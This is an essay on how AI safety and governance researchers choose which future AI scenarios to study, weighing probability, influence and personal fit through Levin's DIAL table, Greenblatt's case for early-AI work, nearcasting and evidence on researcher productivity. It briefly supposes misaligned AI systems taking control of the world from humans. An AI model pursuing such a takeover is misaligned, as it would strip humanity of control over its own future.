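# Choosing which AI scenarios to study: personal fit, influence and diversification

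## What a researcher chooses when choosing an AI scenario

An AI scenario is a description of one way in which artificial intelligence, and the world around it, might develop. AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and AI governance researchers work on the laws and institutions around those systems. Both use scenarios because much of what they study has not happened yet. Someone drafting a treaty on advanced AI, or designing a way to supervise AI systems that do most of a company's research, has to assume something about when such systems will arrive, who will build them and how much warning everyone else will get. Different assumptions make different work worth doing. Nobody can prepare for every scenario, so researchers choose among them, often without noticing. For example, a student who starts a five-year doctorate on a safety problem is assuming that the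 problem will still matter in five years.

### Scenarios and forecasts

Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on scenario planning for AI, defines a scenario as a combination of parameters set to particular values, often with a narrative. A parameter is any uncertain feature of the world that is relevant to strategy. A forecaster estimates how likely an event is or when it will happen, while a scenario writer assumes the event happens and works out the surrounding circumstances and what would help in them. A scenario can therefore be worth studying even if its author thinks it probably won't happen.

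Readers often mistake an illustrative scenario for a prediction. *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a detailed story of very fast AI progress. Toby Ord, a philosopher writing for the research organisation Forethought, notes in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that many media outlets reported it as a precise prediction. Kokotajlo and his colleagues meant it as an important illustration, and by the time they wrote it, Kokotajlo himself put the chance of such AI arriving by 2027 below 50%.

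Planners still need both scenarios and forecasts. An ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most work in some and fail in others. As Convergence Analysis points out, the planner then has to ask which group of scenarios is more likely, and answering that takes forecasting. But forecasts alone aren't enough to decide what to do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening is little help in judging whether any given action would change that chance. They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single predicted date.

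### The assumptions that define a scenario

Four assumptions usually do most of the work: the date, the speed of progress, the technical difficulty of alignment and the leading actors.

A forecast date for AI is not very informative unless it names a milestone. The usual milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. Ord's examples of the threshold include AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend) and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A person's timelines are their probability distribution over when transformative AI, or another named milestone, arrives. Ord's have a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. The date depends heavily on the milestone. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median year for machines that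 outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and nobody knows how hard it will be. The AI company Anthropic considers an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic case for how hard it will be. In the pessimistic case, safety techniques fail, and research is useful mainly for giving other people convincing evidence of that failure. The leading actors are the companies or governments that are furthest ahead, and the size of their lead matters.

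These assumptions tend to be correlated. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Taylor sketch three futures that differ in when AI can carry out all AI research and development by itself, and much else about each future follows from that date.

| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Likely leaders | Speed afterwards | The world at that point |
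|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | One of today's front-running American companies | Rapid, driven largely by software | Much like today, with limited adoption outside software and no binding international agreements |
| 2035 | Probably the United States, with a substantial chance of China; perhaps new companies or a government project | Probably slower | A decade of AI at today's level or above spreading through the economy |
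| 2045 | The United States or China, about equally likely | Probably slower again | AI deeply built into the economy, and a safety community with 20 more years of learning |

A late date is linked to a slow takeoff because the milestone comes later, and progress beyond it is slower, if each gain in AI ability is hard and expensive. AI will also probably automate software improvement, the fastest feedback loop, before it automates chip design and production.

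The scenario a researcher chooses affects which work is most valuable. According to MacAskill and Taylor, detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if AI comes early. Outreach to school and university students is worth much less in the 2027 scenario than in later ones, because the students would not have time to become useful. Building up AI safety research in China is more valuable if AI comes later, both because the work is slow and because China is then more likely to lead.

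The table doesn't specify how hard alignment is. Combining three dates with Anthropic's three cases gives nine futures, and Convergence Analysis builds a similar grid, with slightly different dates, to show why the parameters need to be considered together. If alignment is easy, advanced AI may do more good than harm, so getting it in five years could be better than getting it in twenty. This is true even for someone who might prefer later AI and easier alignment when considering each parameter separately.

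### Too many futures to study

Nine futures are manageable, but each added variable multiplies the number, so the total soon becomes unmanageable. Hua and Belfield, whose work Convergence Analysis reviews, asked how well European Union competition law could be enforced as AI develops. They used five variables: the key inputs to AI progress, its speed, the capability of the systems, the number of leading actors, and the nature of those actors and their relations. Four variables had three possible values and one had six, which gives 486 combinations. They assessed the law against each variable separately instead of working through the combinations, so they lost most of the interactions that the nine-cell grid shows.

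Kilian and colleagues used fourteen variables, four with four values and ten with three. That makes 15,116,544 combinations, too many for a reader to go through one by one. They surveyed experts and used a computer to group the results into four scenarios.

Most of those millions are contradictory or nearly identical, so there are far fewer to choose from. Someone still has to narrow them down, and likelihood is only one of the grounds they use. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, built its set from nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations. CFG explains in its account of the method that it left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models for free and no large-scale misuse follows. It considered these futures plausible but dropped them because misuse mattered more for policy and it wanted to limit the number of scenarios. Its published set,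 *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each.

Ord calls it clearly a mistake to act on only the most likely future, which for a researcher would mean studying that scenario and ignoring the rest. As an example, he divides Kokotajlo's probability distribution for the arrival of transformative AI by American presidential term. This gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later still. A plan that assumed the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong. It would include no hedge against early arrival and would make no use of the extra years if AI came late.

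Which scenario is "most likely" also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. If Hua and Belfield's 486 combinations were equally probable, each would have a chance of about 0.2%. Adding detail to a scenario can only lower its probability, but a scenario needs detail to be useful to a researcher, so even the most likely detailed scenario is very unlikely.

Military planners have long had to prepare for conflicts whose likelihood is disputed. According to Sarma and colleagues, they choose contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding, and they prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without waiting for agreement on its odds.

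Studying only one future also makes it hard to tell which findings are specific to it. In *Triangulating on Possible Futures*, Salovaara and Vahvelainen (2025) had participants play freelance analysts who judged business news with the help of two imagined AI systems. One system helped the analysts build their own expertise, while the other used their judgements to train a model that would eventually absorb their skills. Some findings appeared in both futures and others in only one, a difference that a study of either system alone could not have shown.

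### Probability, influence and fit

Suppose a piece of work pays off only if the future it was designed for arrives. Its expected value is then the probability of that future multiplied by the good the work would do there. How much good depends partly on the situation and partly on the person, which gives the basic rule:

**value of a person's work on a future = probability × influence × personal fit**

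Influence is how much one more unit of work on a scenario would improve the outcome if that scenario happens, taking into account what other people are doing. Many writers call it leverage. Personal fit is how much useful work a particular person can do on that scenario, through skill, experience and access to decision-makers. MacAskill and Taylor, for example, don't separate the two. They multiply probability by leverage, and let leverage vary with a person's skills and money. Separating them makes it easier to see which one is the main reason for a decision.

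Take two futures with invented numbers. In future A, transformative AI arrives in the late 2030s, after many people have gone to work on the problem. In future B it arrives within a few years and few people are ready. A researcher who already works inside a leading AI company might score them like this:

| | Probability | Influence | Personal fit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 60% | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
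| Future B | 20% | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Future A is three times as likely as future B but still scores lower. (Other futures account for the remaining 20% of the probability.) Only the ratios matter, so a fit of 1.5 for B means that this person gets 50% more done per year on B than on A.

The result is fragile. If the same person had equal fit for both futures, B would fall to 1.0, behind A. If fit stayed the same but B's probability dropped to 15%, B would fall to about 1.1, also behind A. With inputs this rough, a narrow lead should not count for much. The rule is useful because it stops anyone from deciding on one factor alone. Choosing the most likely future is right for a single researcher only when influence and fit differ too little to outweigh the gap in probability.

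The value of work that helps in more than one future is the sum of its values in each. A project that did 60% as much good as the specialised work in each of A and B would score 0.72 + 0.9 = 1.62, which is higher than the score for specialising in either.

### One researcher, a funder, a whole field

The rule applies to one person making one choice. Other choosers face different problems, so advice that is sound for one can be wrong for another.

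A single researcher has only a few years of work to commit at a time and can't usefully split them among ten projects, so personal fit weighs heavily. An organisation or funder can back several projects at once and hire skills it lacks, though hiring takes time. MacAskill and Taylor expect that if AI comes early, efforts to prevent an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems gain control of the world from humans, will run short of people before money, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two. They therefore find it plausible that, even with the same beliefs about when AI will arrive, researchers and funders working on this risk should focus on different scenarios. Researchers and policymakers who know the subject and can start now would concentrate on early AI, while funders would get more from futures around 2035.

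The field has a portfolio, the spread of everyone's effort across futures, even if nobody planned it. If every researcher followed the table above, all of them would work on future B, and nobody would work on a future with a 60% chance. The table would be out of date well before then, because each extra person working on the same future tends to add less than the one before. Once B's influence fell from 5 to below 4, the next researcher with the same fit would do better on A.

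In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord argues that governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeframe, but that individuals need not each hedge across all of them. He thinks people who can achieve something now should carry on, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not give it up because AI might come first. He considers it a mistake to treat one's chosen date as certain and let everyone else make the same bet.

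Four positions run through the debate about how to choose:

- Go where influence is greatest. A 2026 post in the newsletter Multiplier takes this view of AI timelines, and advises people to weight each period by how much their own work could change the decisions made in it.
- Go where personal fit is greatest, because people differ widely in what they can do well and know more about their own abilities than about the future.
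- Spread the field's effort across many futures, so that no important one goes without anybody.
- Prefer robust work, which does acceptably well across many futures even if it is the best choice in none of them, because the probabilities are too uncertain to bet on.

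## The case for studying the futures where work changes most

People who advise researchers to study the futures they can influence most still take probability into account, but they think influence differs enough between futures to change which one should get priority. In 2026 Trevor Levin and Ryan Greenblatt both applied this reasoning to when transformative AI will arrive, and concluded that scenarios where it arrives early deserve more work than their probability alone would justify.

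People who favor studying futures where transformative AI comes soon have two main reasons. The first is neglectedness, meaning how little work others are doing, or would do, on a future. If transformative AI is twenty years away, many more people, including heads of government, will probably work on the problem before it arrives, and existing projects will have time to pay off. The second is tractability, meaning how much progress a given amount of work makes. If AI comes soon, researchers probably already know which companies and countries will build it, roughly which techniques they will use, and who will be in office. Someone drafting a policy for 2028 can address it to actual people, unlike someone drafting one for 2045.

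### Counting decisions instead of years

Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (2026) takes this view in Multiplier, the newsletter of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Levin works through the argument using a career decision that he admits is greatly simplified. A student is considering a master's degree in public policy that would run from January 2027 to December 2028. With the degree, the student would do 40% more good per year than by going straight into an entry-level policy job. This advantage disappears after 2036, when the rest of the student's CV matters more.

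Suppose the student treats a median estimate for transformative AI, the end of 2033, as a deadline. Going straight to work gives seven years of work before then. Taking the degree leaves five years, each worth 1.4 ordinary years, so the two options tie at seven.

But the median leaves out the spread of possible dates. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, the graduate has done no work and the other student has done two years. If it arrives after 2036, the graduate has done eight years of work at 1.4, or 11.2, against the other student's ten. When Levin weights the possible dates by probability, in four-year blocks, the degree comes out barely ahead.

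Levin next asks when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, rather than counting the years before AI. People have probably made some of these decisions already. Others will come shortly before or after the first AI that could cause human extinction, and if humanity gets through that period, people will still have to decide what to do with AI's abilities. Levin calls the share of these decisions that falls in a given period that period's decision importance.

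He takes his shares from Greenblatt, who endorsed them in conversation: about 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. These are noticeably later than Greenblatt's forecasts of what AI will be able to do. As Levin reads them, those forecasts gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by September 2028, and a 50% chance by March 2031.

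A student who goes straight to work is present for 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of decision importance. The graduate misses the first 15 and gets 1.4 × 45 = 63 from the rest. The 40 points after 2036 don't affect the comparison, because the degree has no effect by then. Levin describes this as a more decisive win for the degree, although the margin is only 5%.

### Adding influence

Levin's last step is to multiply each period's decision importance by how much a person's work could change the decisions in it. He gives the years before 2029 a multiplier of 3, the years from 2029 to 2036 a multiplier of 1, and later years one third. He then divides each product by their total, 103.3, to turn them back into percentages. He calls the result the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

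| Period | Decision importance | Multiplier | Product | DIAL share | DIAL share with 1.5 in place of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% | 28% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% | 31% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% | 25% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% | 16% |

Going straight to work is now clearly better than getting the degree. Levin compares it to choosing to "show up to the fire immediately with a less powerful hose." The student who goes straight to work gets 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, while the graduate still gets 63. To break even, the degree would have to double the student's output per year instead of raising it by 40%.

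A researcher who studies late AI is in a weaker position than the student. The degree is fairly flexible, because if nothing dramatic happens before 2029, the graduate is more useful in every remaining future. The researcher also faces the neglectedness problem, since many others will have joined in by then, and has to guess at a situation that may look quite different from the present.

### How much depends on the multiplier

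The figure of 3 is weakly supported. Levin says he crudely adapted it from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving. He says the multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong", and his only defense of them is that the arguments for larger ratios seem about as good as the arguments for smaller ones.

If the multiplier for the years before 2029 is 1.5 instead of 3, going straight to work scores 67.5 and the degree scores 63. Going straight to work still scores higher, but by 7% instead of 43%. The two options break even at a multiplier of 1.2, so if the rest of the example is right, skipping the degree is better even for someone who thinks work on the next two years has only a modest advantage.

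Some of the 15 points may also fall before January 2027, when the student would enrol, and the student can't influence those futures with or without the degree. With a multiplier of 3, the degree is the worse choice if more than 6 of the 15 points fall in 2027 and 2028. With a multiplier of 1.5, it is the worse choice only if more than 12 do.

The ranking of the periods depends more on the multiplier than the verdict on the degree does. With Levin's multiplier of 3, the years before 2029 are by far the most valuable to work on, but with 1.5, the period from 2029 to 2032 is more valuable. This matters to a researcher choosing what to study, because the choice also depends on personal fit. To justify choosing 2033–2036 over the years before 2029, someone would need to be 2.25 times as productive on the later period with a multiplier of 3, but only 13% more productive with 1.5. Differences of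 13% between people and topics are common.

The calculation also assumes that work has its effect in the period when someone does it. That is roughly right for a junior official drafting a memo for a decision next month, but it describes research poorly, since ministers might not use a 2027 study of treaty verification until 2031. Counting delayed benefits would make starting now look even better, but it would also mean that working now and working on early-AI scenarios are separate choices.

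Levin doesn't treat his result as a call to reorganise the field. He isn't sure that the current spread of AI safety work is far from what his figures imply, and he doesn't claim that nobody should take a master's degree. (He is on a four-year leave from his own, and will probably not go back.)

### Greenblatt's reply to Ord

Levin took his decision shares and his reasons for a high multiplier from Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. Greenblatt had made his case earlier in 2026, in a reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*.

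He accepts Ord's main point, that people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates, but disputes what it seems to imply about what people should work on. He thinks most people should focus on early AI, or at least that most quality-adjusted labour should go there.

He argues partly from neglectedness and tractability. He adds that early AI is riskier and that most kinds of work achieve more in riskier futures, though he says this depends on his own views about how high the risk is and which interventions are best. He also expects people to think better about things that are close. Psychologists distinguish a concrete, practical "near" mode of thought from an abstract "far" mode that is more prone to wishful thinking, and work on early AI keeps researchers in the near mode. Finally, he expects work for early AI to carry over to later AI better than the reverse.

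Greenblatt's case also depends on early AI being fairly likely. He put the chance of full automation of AI research and development at perhaps 25% within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He says these figures are close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone else, and he gives them in that form because forecasters who all adjust towards one another can end up counting the same opinion several times. Deferring to other experts widens his distribution and makes its median later, but some of those experts also raise his probability of very early AI, so his advice hardly changes.

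Levin's table allows a rough check of the word "most". If early AI means AI before 2033, 68% of the value is early under the DIAL shares, and 59% with the lower multiplier. Much of that comes from discounting the distant future. If the years after 2036 counted at full weight and the early multiplier were 1.5, only 44% would fall before 2033. Someone can therefore accept that early work has an advantage but reject Greenblatt's conclusion by denying that late work has a large disadvantage.

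In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord agrees that work on early AI is more concrete and more neglected, and objects only to telling everyone to do it. The practical disagreement is therefore about how much of the field's effort should go to early AI. Greenblatt's "most people" allows for a minority who prepare for later dates.

Much AI safety work aims to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI. Other work, which Greenblatt calls work on "better futures", aims to improve what happens if there is no takeover, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. The counterargument he takes most seriously is that much of the field should be preparing for late AI, because better futures should get a large share of all effort and work on them has more influence if AI comes late. Forethought supports the second premise, and thinks such work has the most influence if AI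 is more than ten years away. Greenblatt accepts neither premise at present, but says he is very uncertain about both.

This objection relies on the same method Greenblatt uses but leads to the opposite advice. A researcher can't judge where influence is greatest before deciding what the work is meant to influence.

### When the forecasts move

Early in 2026, Greenblatt almost doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from around 15% to just under 30%. He explains the change in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). One reason was that he had underestimated AI's ability to do software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected AI to manage tasks of this kind that were about 4 times as long as the standard test tasks it could manage, but the figure turned out to be about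 20 times. He warned that his estimates were unstable and that he often changed them on reflection.

Greenblatt underestimated progress again later in the year. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) In November the evaluation organisation METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. It would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Greenblatt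 nevertheless said he had been seriously wrong, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports, and he called the findings a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years.

Other forecasters have also shortened their timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, introduce a milestone at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

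Levin published his table in June, before these changes, and a small change to its first row alters the result. If the share of decision importance before 2029 rises from 15% to 18% and the other periods' shares shrink in proportion, starting work now is better than the degree even with a multiplier of 1, meaning no adjustment for influence. Decision importance need not follow the forecasts closely, since some important decisions come well after the automation of research. But a slight shift in the same direction would be enough to make starting work now the better choice for the student.

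Earlier forecasts lower the multiplier. As more people come to expect AI in 2027, more of them will work on it, and early AI becomes less neglected. A multiplier derived from a 2024 survey doesn't reflect that change, so someone who updates the probabilities but keeps the old multiplier will probably overstate the case for early AI.

### Nearcasting

The tractability argument is older than this debate. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, built a method around it. *AI Strategy Nearcasting* starts from a difficulty he faced as a grantmaker: many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another. It is hard to settle which theory is right when transformative AI may be any number of decades away.

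His answer was nearcasting, which means assuming that the key events happen in a world otherwise fairly similar to today's, usually soon and with the methods that AI companies already use. The name comes from nowcasting, as when the website FiveThirtyEight estimated who would win an election if it were held that day, which is easier than predicting the result on the actual election day.

Karnofsky's own nearcast is about an imaginary company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its models mainly by having people rate their work on a wide range of tasks. It can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a less careful rival overtaking it. One needs these details to assess which safety measures Magma should use in those months, how likely they are to work, and when it should release the system.

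He argued that the futures that fit a nearcast best are not only easier to analyze but also the ones where thinking in advance is most useful. AI comes soonest in those futures, so people have the least time to work things out as they go. Thinking in advance is especially useful if AI takes most of the world by surprise.

The obvious objection is that this favours futures that are easy to picture. If everyone studies the future that resembles the present, the field will learn very little about the others, however likely they may be. The assumptions can also distort the picture. In Karnofsky's scenario, transformative AI is a year away and the world still looks like today's, so takeoff must be extremely fast, and he expected reality to differ on that point. We also can't check a nearcast the way we can check a poll against an election result. Karnofsky conceded that people may be bad at reasoning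 about hypothetical futures and that any nearcast would later look silly in some respects.

He replied that a nearcast is a place to start. Once researchers know what Magma should do, they can ask how the real situation is likely to differ and which recommendations would change. They can also repeat the exercise every few years and see which conclusions last. He thought this might teach more than endlessly refining a picture of AI thirty years away. Some features of the future are also predictable even when the details aren't. Climate scientists can forecast warming over several decades, though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day next month.

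The reply works well against the complaint that nearcasts will be wrong. It is weaker against the complaint about neglecting other futures, because it relies on researchers going on to the second step. They may never reach it, since the first step is easier and there is always more of it to do. Only the argument about stakes answers the complaint about neglect, and that argument depends on a substantial chance that AI will come early.

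Four years later, one of Karnofsky's assumptions is already outdated. Ord points out in the same interview that the big recent gains in mathematics and coding came from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. A safety plan designed to address the weaknesses of human ratings would need revising for such models. The assumption of an early date has held up better. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI will take over AI research in 2027. If they are right, this will happen at companies and under governments that researchers can already study.

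## The case for studying what one is best placed to study

Even if scenarios in which AI arrives early deserve most of the field's effort, a particular researcher may do more good by working on something else. A secondary-school pupil can do almost nothing about an AI system that arrives next year, however much that year matters, while a minister's adviser may do a great deal. People who choose by personal fit think these differences in influence are usually larger than the differences in importance between scenarios.

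*Personal fit*, an article from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives an example. Suppose someone would be average at one job and in the top 30% at another, and the top 30% produce twice as much as the average. The second job is then the better choice unless the first does more than twice as much good on average.

Some estimates of the gap between futures are smaller than that. MacAskill and Taylor at Forethought think a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if full automation of AI research comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027. If the two dates were equally likely, someone who could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should choose the 2027 scenario only if they could lower the risk in it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. A job at a leading AI company could easily make that much difference.

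Levin's figures are less favourable to this view. His table gives the years before 2029 about 3.4 times the weight of all the years after 2036, so a researcher would have to be about 3.4 times as productive on late AI as on early AI to prefer it. Youth or a complete lack of access could produce a gap that large, but a moderate difference in skill would not.

### Ana and Ben

When several people are choosing what to study, each person's best option also depends on what the others can do. Suppose Ana and Ben could each work on early or late AI, and a unit of useful work is worth the same on either.

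| | Early AI | Late AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 |

Ana and Ben produce 14 units if Ana works on early AI and Ben on late AI, but only 10 if they swap. Ana is better at both, but she would produce 4 fewer units on late AI than on early AI, while Ben would produce the same amount on either. Ben therefore has a comparative advantage in late AI, even though he is worse than Ana at both.

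The two would also produce 14 units if both worked on early AI. Diminishing returns favour Ben working on late AI, because his 4 units would add less to a problem that Ana has already worked on than to one that nobody has touched. Now suppose that each future must get one of them, and that a unit of work on late AI is worth *w* units on early AI. Sending Ana to early AI gives 10 + 4*w*, and sending Ben there gives 4 + 6*w*. Ana should therefore take early AI as long as *w* is below 3, which allows for a fairly large difference in importance.

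A person's comparative advantage can lie in the job they are worse at. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* describes a group that needs one researcher and one person doing outreach. Carlie would produce 2 units in research and 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 and 4. Dave should do research, even though he would produce four times as much in outreach, because the group then produces 8 units (7 + 1) instead of 6 (2 + 4). The textbook method of comparing ratios would wrongly put Dave in outreach, where he is 57% as productive as Carlie, compared with 50% in research. When each person fills one whole post, the group should instead compare how much output it would lose by moving each person from outreach to research, which is 5 units for Carlie and 3 for Dave.

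This works only if people respond to one another's choices. If Dave will take the outreach post whatever Carlie does, she should do research and produce her 2 units. She also needs to know what Dave can do, and most researchers know little about the other people who might take up a topic. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests starting with the option where one would do the most good alone, and adjusting if there is evidence about other people.

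Comparative advantage is easiest to work out between two people who know each other. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and a man called Matt were both deciding whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so they chose those roles. For larger groups, *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at* recommends applying for jobs and letting the hiring manager decide, because the manager can see the other candidates.

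### Skill and access

Oscar Delaney applies this reasoning to AI in *What timelines to act on*. He thinks people at leading AI developers and in key government roles should focus more on scenarios where AI arrives very early, and high-school students more on those where it arrives late, even if they all agree on how likely each date is. For the community as a whole, he tentatively suggests planning for the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI has arrived, which is somewhat earlier than the median. Individuals would then plan for an earlier or later date depending on their fit.

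The kind of work someone does well matters too. Some international agreements need many steps that must happen in sequence, and a movement needs years to grow. Delaney points out that someone who is best at this kind of work is relying on AI coming late.

Several other personal facts affect the choice. Many government jobs are open only to citizens, and getting citizenship usually takes years, so a foreigner who needs it to be useful is better placed to work on late AI scenarios. Someone with friends in the American government or at AI companies can have an effect quickly. Someone who knows many talented students is better placed to recruit them, but that has its effect later. Savings determine how long a person can go without a salary while building a new line of work.

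Skill and access can lead people to opposite conclusions. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* (2020), Kokotajlo asked whether he should give extra weight to early or late AI. He leaned towards early AI because of access. He was only a few acquaintances away from researchers at OpenAI, and he expected Asian companies or governments to be more likely to build AI if it came later.

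One respondent to Kokotajlo's question chose a scenario that suited his skills. He thought he was much better at finding new insights and paradigms than most deep learning researchers, so he expected to have the most influence in a future where a new insight led to powerful AI. He also warned Kokotajlo not to confuse a country's influence with his own. America's influence over AI could decline while a particular American's grew, just as one person's income can rise when the economy shrinks. Another respondent set aside any date less than four years away, expecting to have little influence or ability by then.

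### How much researchers differ

There is good evidence that scientists differ enormously in output. *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (2024) cites a survey of more than 17,000 academics in 11 European countries, in which the most productive tenth produced about half of the research.

*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) estimates researchers' productivity without using publication counts, which are a crude measure. It uses a survey that asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. Professors who can produce more knowledge with an extra hour or dollar should be willing to give up more salary for it, so the answers indicate how productive each professor expects to be. Within broad fields, professors at the 90th percentile were about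 52 times as productive as those at the 10th. Comparing people in narrower fields and adjusting for other differences reduced the ratio to about 29. Bertolotti and colleagues treat their results as plausible upper bounds because the estimates rely on professors' beliefs and hypothetical choices.

In fields like these, a slightly better fit could matter a lot. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) estimates that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make a person's expected output several times higher. The article summarises a review of the research, Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?*, and warns that people often oversell such differences. Large differences in outcomes also don't show that anyone can predict who will do best, because luck alone can produce them.

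Readers of the review objected that citations exaggerate differences in ability, because scientists tend to cite papers that are already well known. A funder may therefore lose very little by backing the second-best scientist, even if the best one gets a thousand times as many citations. Another explanation for large differences is that research output depends on several abilities multiplied together, but this doesn't necessarily produce many extreme performers. If output were the product of two abilities, each distributed like IQ scores, the top 1% of people would produce only about 1.6% of the total.

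A bigger problem is that the ratio of 29 compares different people, while a researcher choosing between futures has to compare her own output on each. If she is 29 times as productive as a colleague on every topic, that gives her no reason to prefer studying either early or late AI. Only ability that is specific to a topic or setting matters for this choice.

Nobody seems to have measured that part for AI futures, and research on scientific careers mostly leaves it mixed up with general ability. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) models the impact of each work as a fixed personal factor multiplied by luck. If the personal factor really stays the same whatever someone works on, it can't help them choose a topic. (It may not even measure talent. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that scientists copying references from one another could produce the same pattern.)

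Some evidence suggests that the setting matters. 80,000 Hours describes a study in which star investment analysts tended to fall in industry rankings after another firm hired them away, which suggests that their old team and firm had contributed to their success. Access to the right people may matter too. *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers* found that junior scientists who published with a top scientist had 14–19% higher odds of being top scientists themselves in the twentieth year of their careers. That holds after adjusting for their early output, impact and institution, but top scientists may just be good at spotting promising coauthors. Effects of this size could decide between two futures of similar importance, but could not overcome a gap like the one in Levin's table.

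### Predicting fit

A difference in fit is useful only to someone who can see it in advance. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* lists how strongly various hiring tests correlate with later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These are some of the figures:

| Test | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 |
| Sample of the work | 0.33 |
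| Match between interests and job | 0.24 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 |

Even the best of these predicts performance only weakly. If interview scores and performance both followed a bell curve, a person with an above-average score would have about a 64% chance of performing above average. The studies also cover performance only a couple of years ahead.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, reanalysed earlier results and found that they overstated how well hiring tests predict job performance. Employers see the performance only of people they hire, so the data leave out rejected applicants who would have done badly. To compensate, researchers adjust the correlations between test scores and performance upwards. Sackett and colleagues concluded that these adjustments had often been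 too large, and lowered most estimates by 0.10 to 0.20. Other psychologists still defend larger adjustments.

A long track record is more informative. Kwiek and Roszka (2024), in *Are Scientists Changing their Research Productivity Classes When They Move Up*, compared the output of 4,165 Polish associate professors with their own output as assistant professors. Of those now in the top tenth of their field, 46.5% had been in the top tenth before, and none had been in the bottom tenth. These scientists all stayed in academia long enough to be promoted, and the study ranked them within their fields, so it can't show how well they would have done at something quite different.

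A single success is much weaker evidence of future success. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) followed researchers from 2022 to 2025 and found that a single appearance among the highly cited had little predictive value, but researchers with higher scores tended to keep producing highly cited work.

Early-career researchers have the most freedom to choose what to study, but the least evidence to guide that choice. Many forecasts of scientific success use the h-index. A researcher has an h-index of 10 if ten of their papers have at least ten citations each. The index can never fall, so forecasts of it look accurate partly because they include past success. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that forecasts of only the increase are much less accurate, and almost worthless for researchers early in their careers. *Early-career factors largely determine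 the future impact of prominent researchers* reports a much stronger link between early and later success, but its sample includes only people who became prominent, so it leaves out those who started well but did not.

Access is easier to judge than talent, because a researcher already knows her age, her citizenship and whether officials will talk to her. Delaney's advice to school pupils and government staff therefore does not depend on predicting anyone's ability. Contacts go out of date, though, so knowing today's company executives is more useful if AI comes in 2028 than if it comes in 2045.

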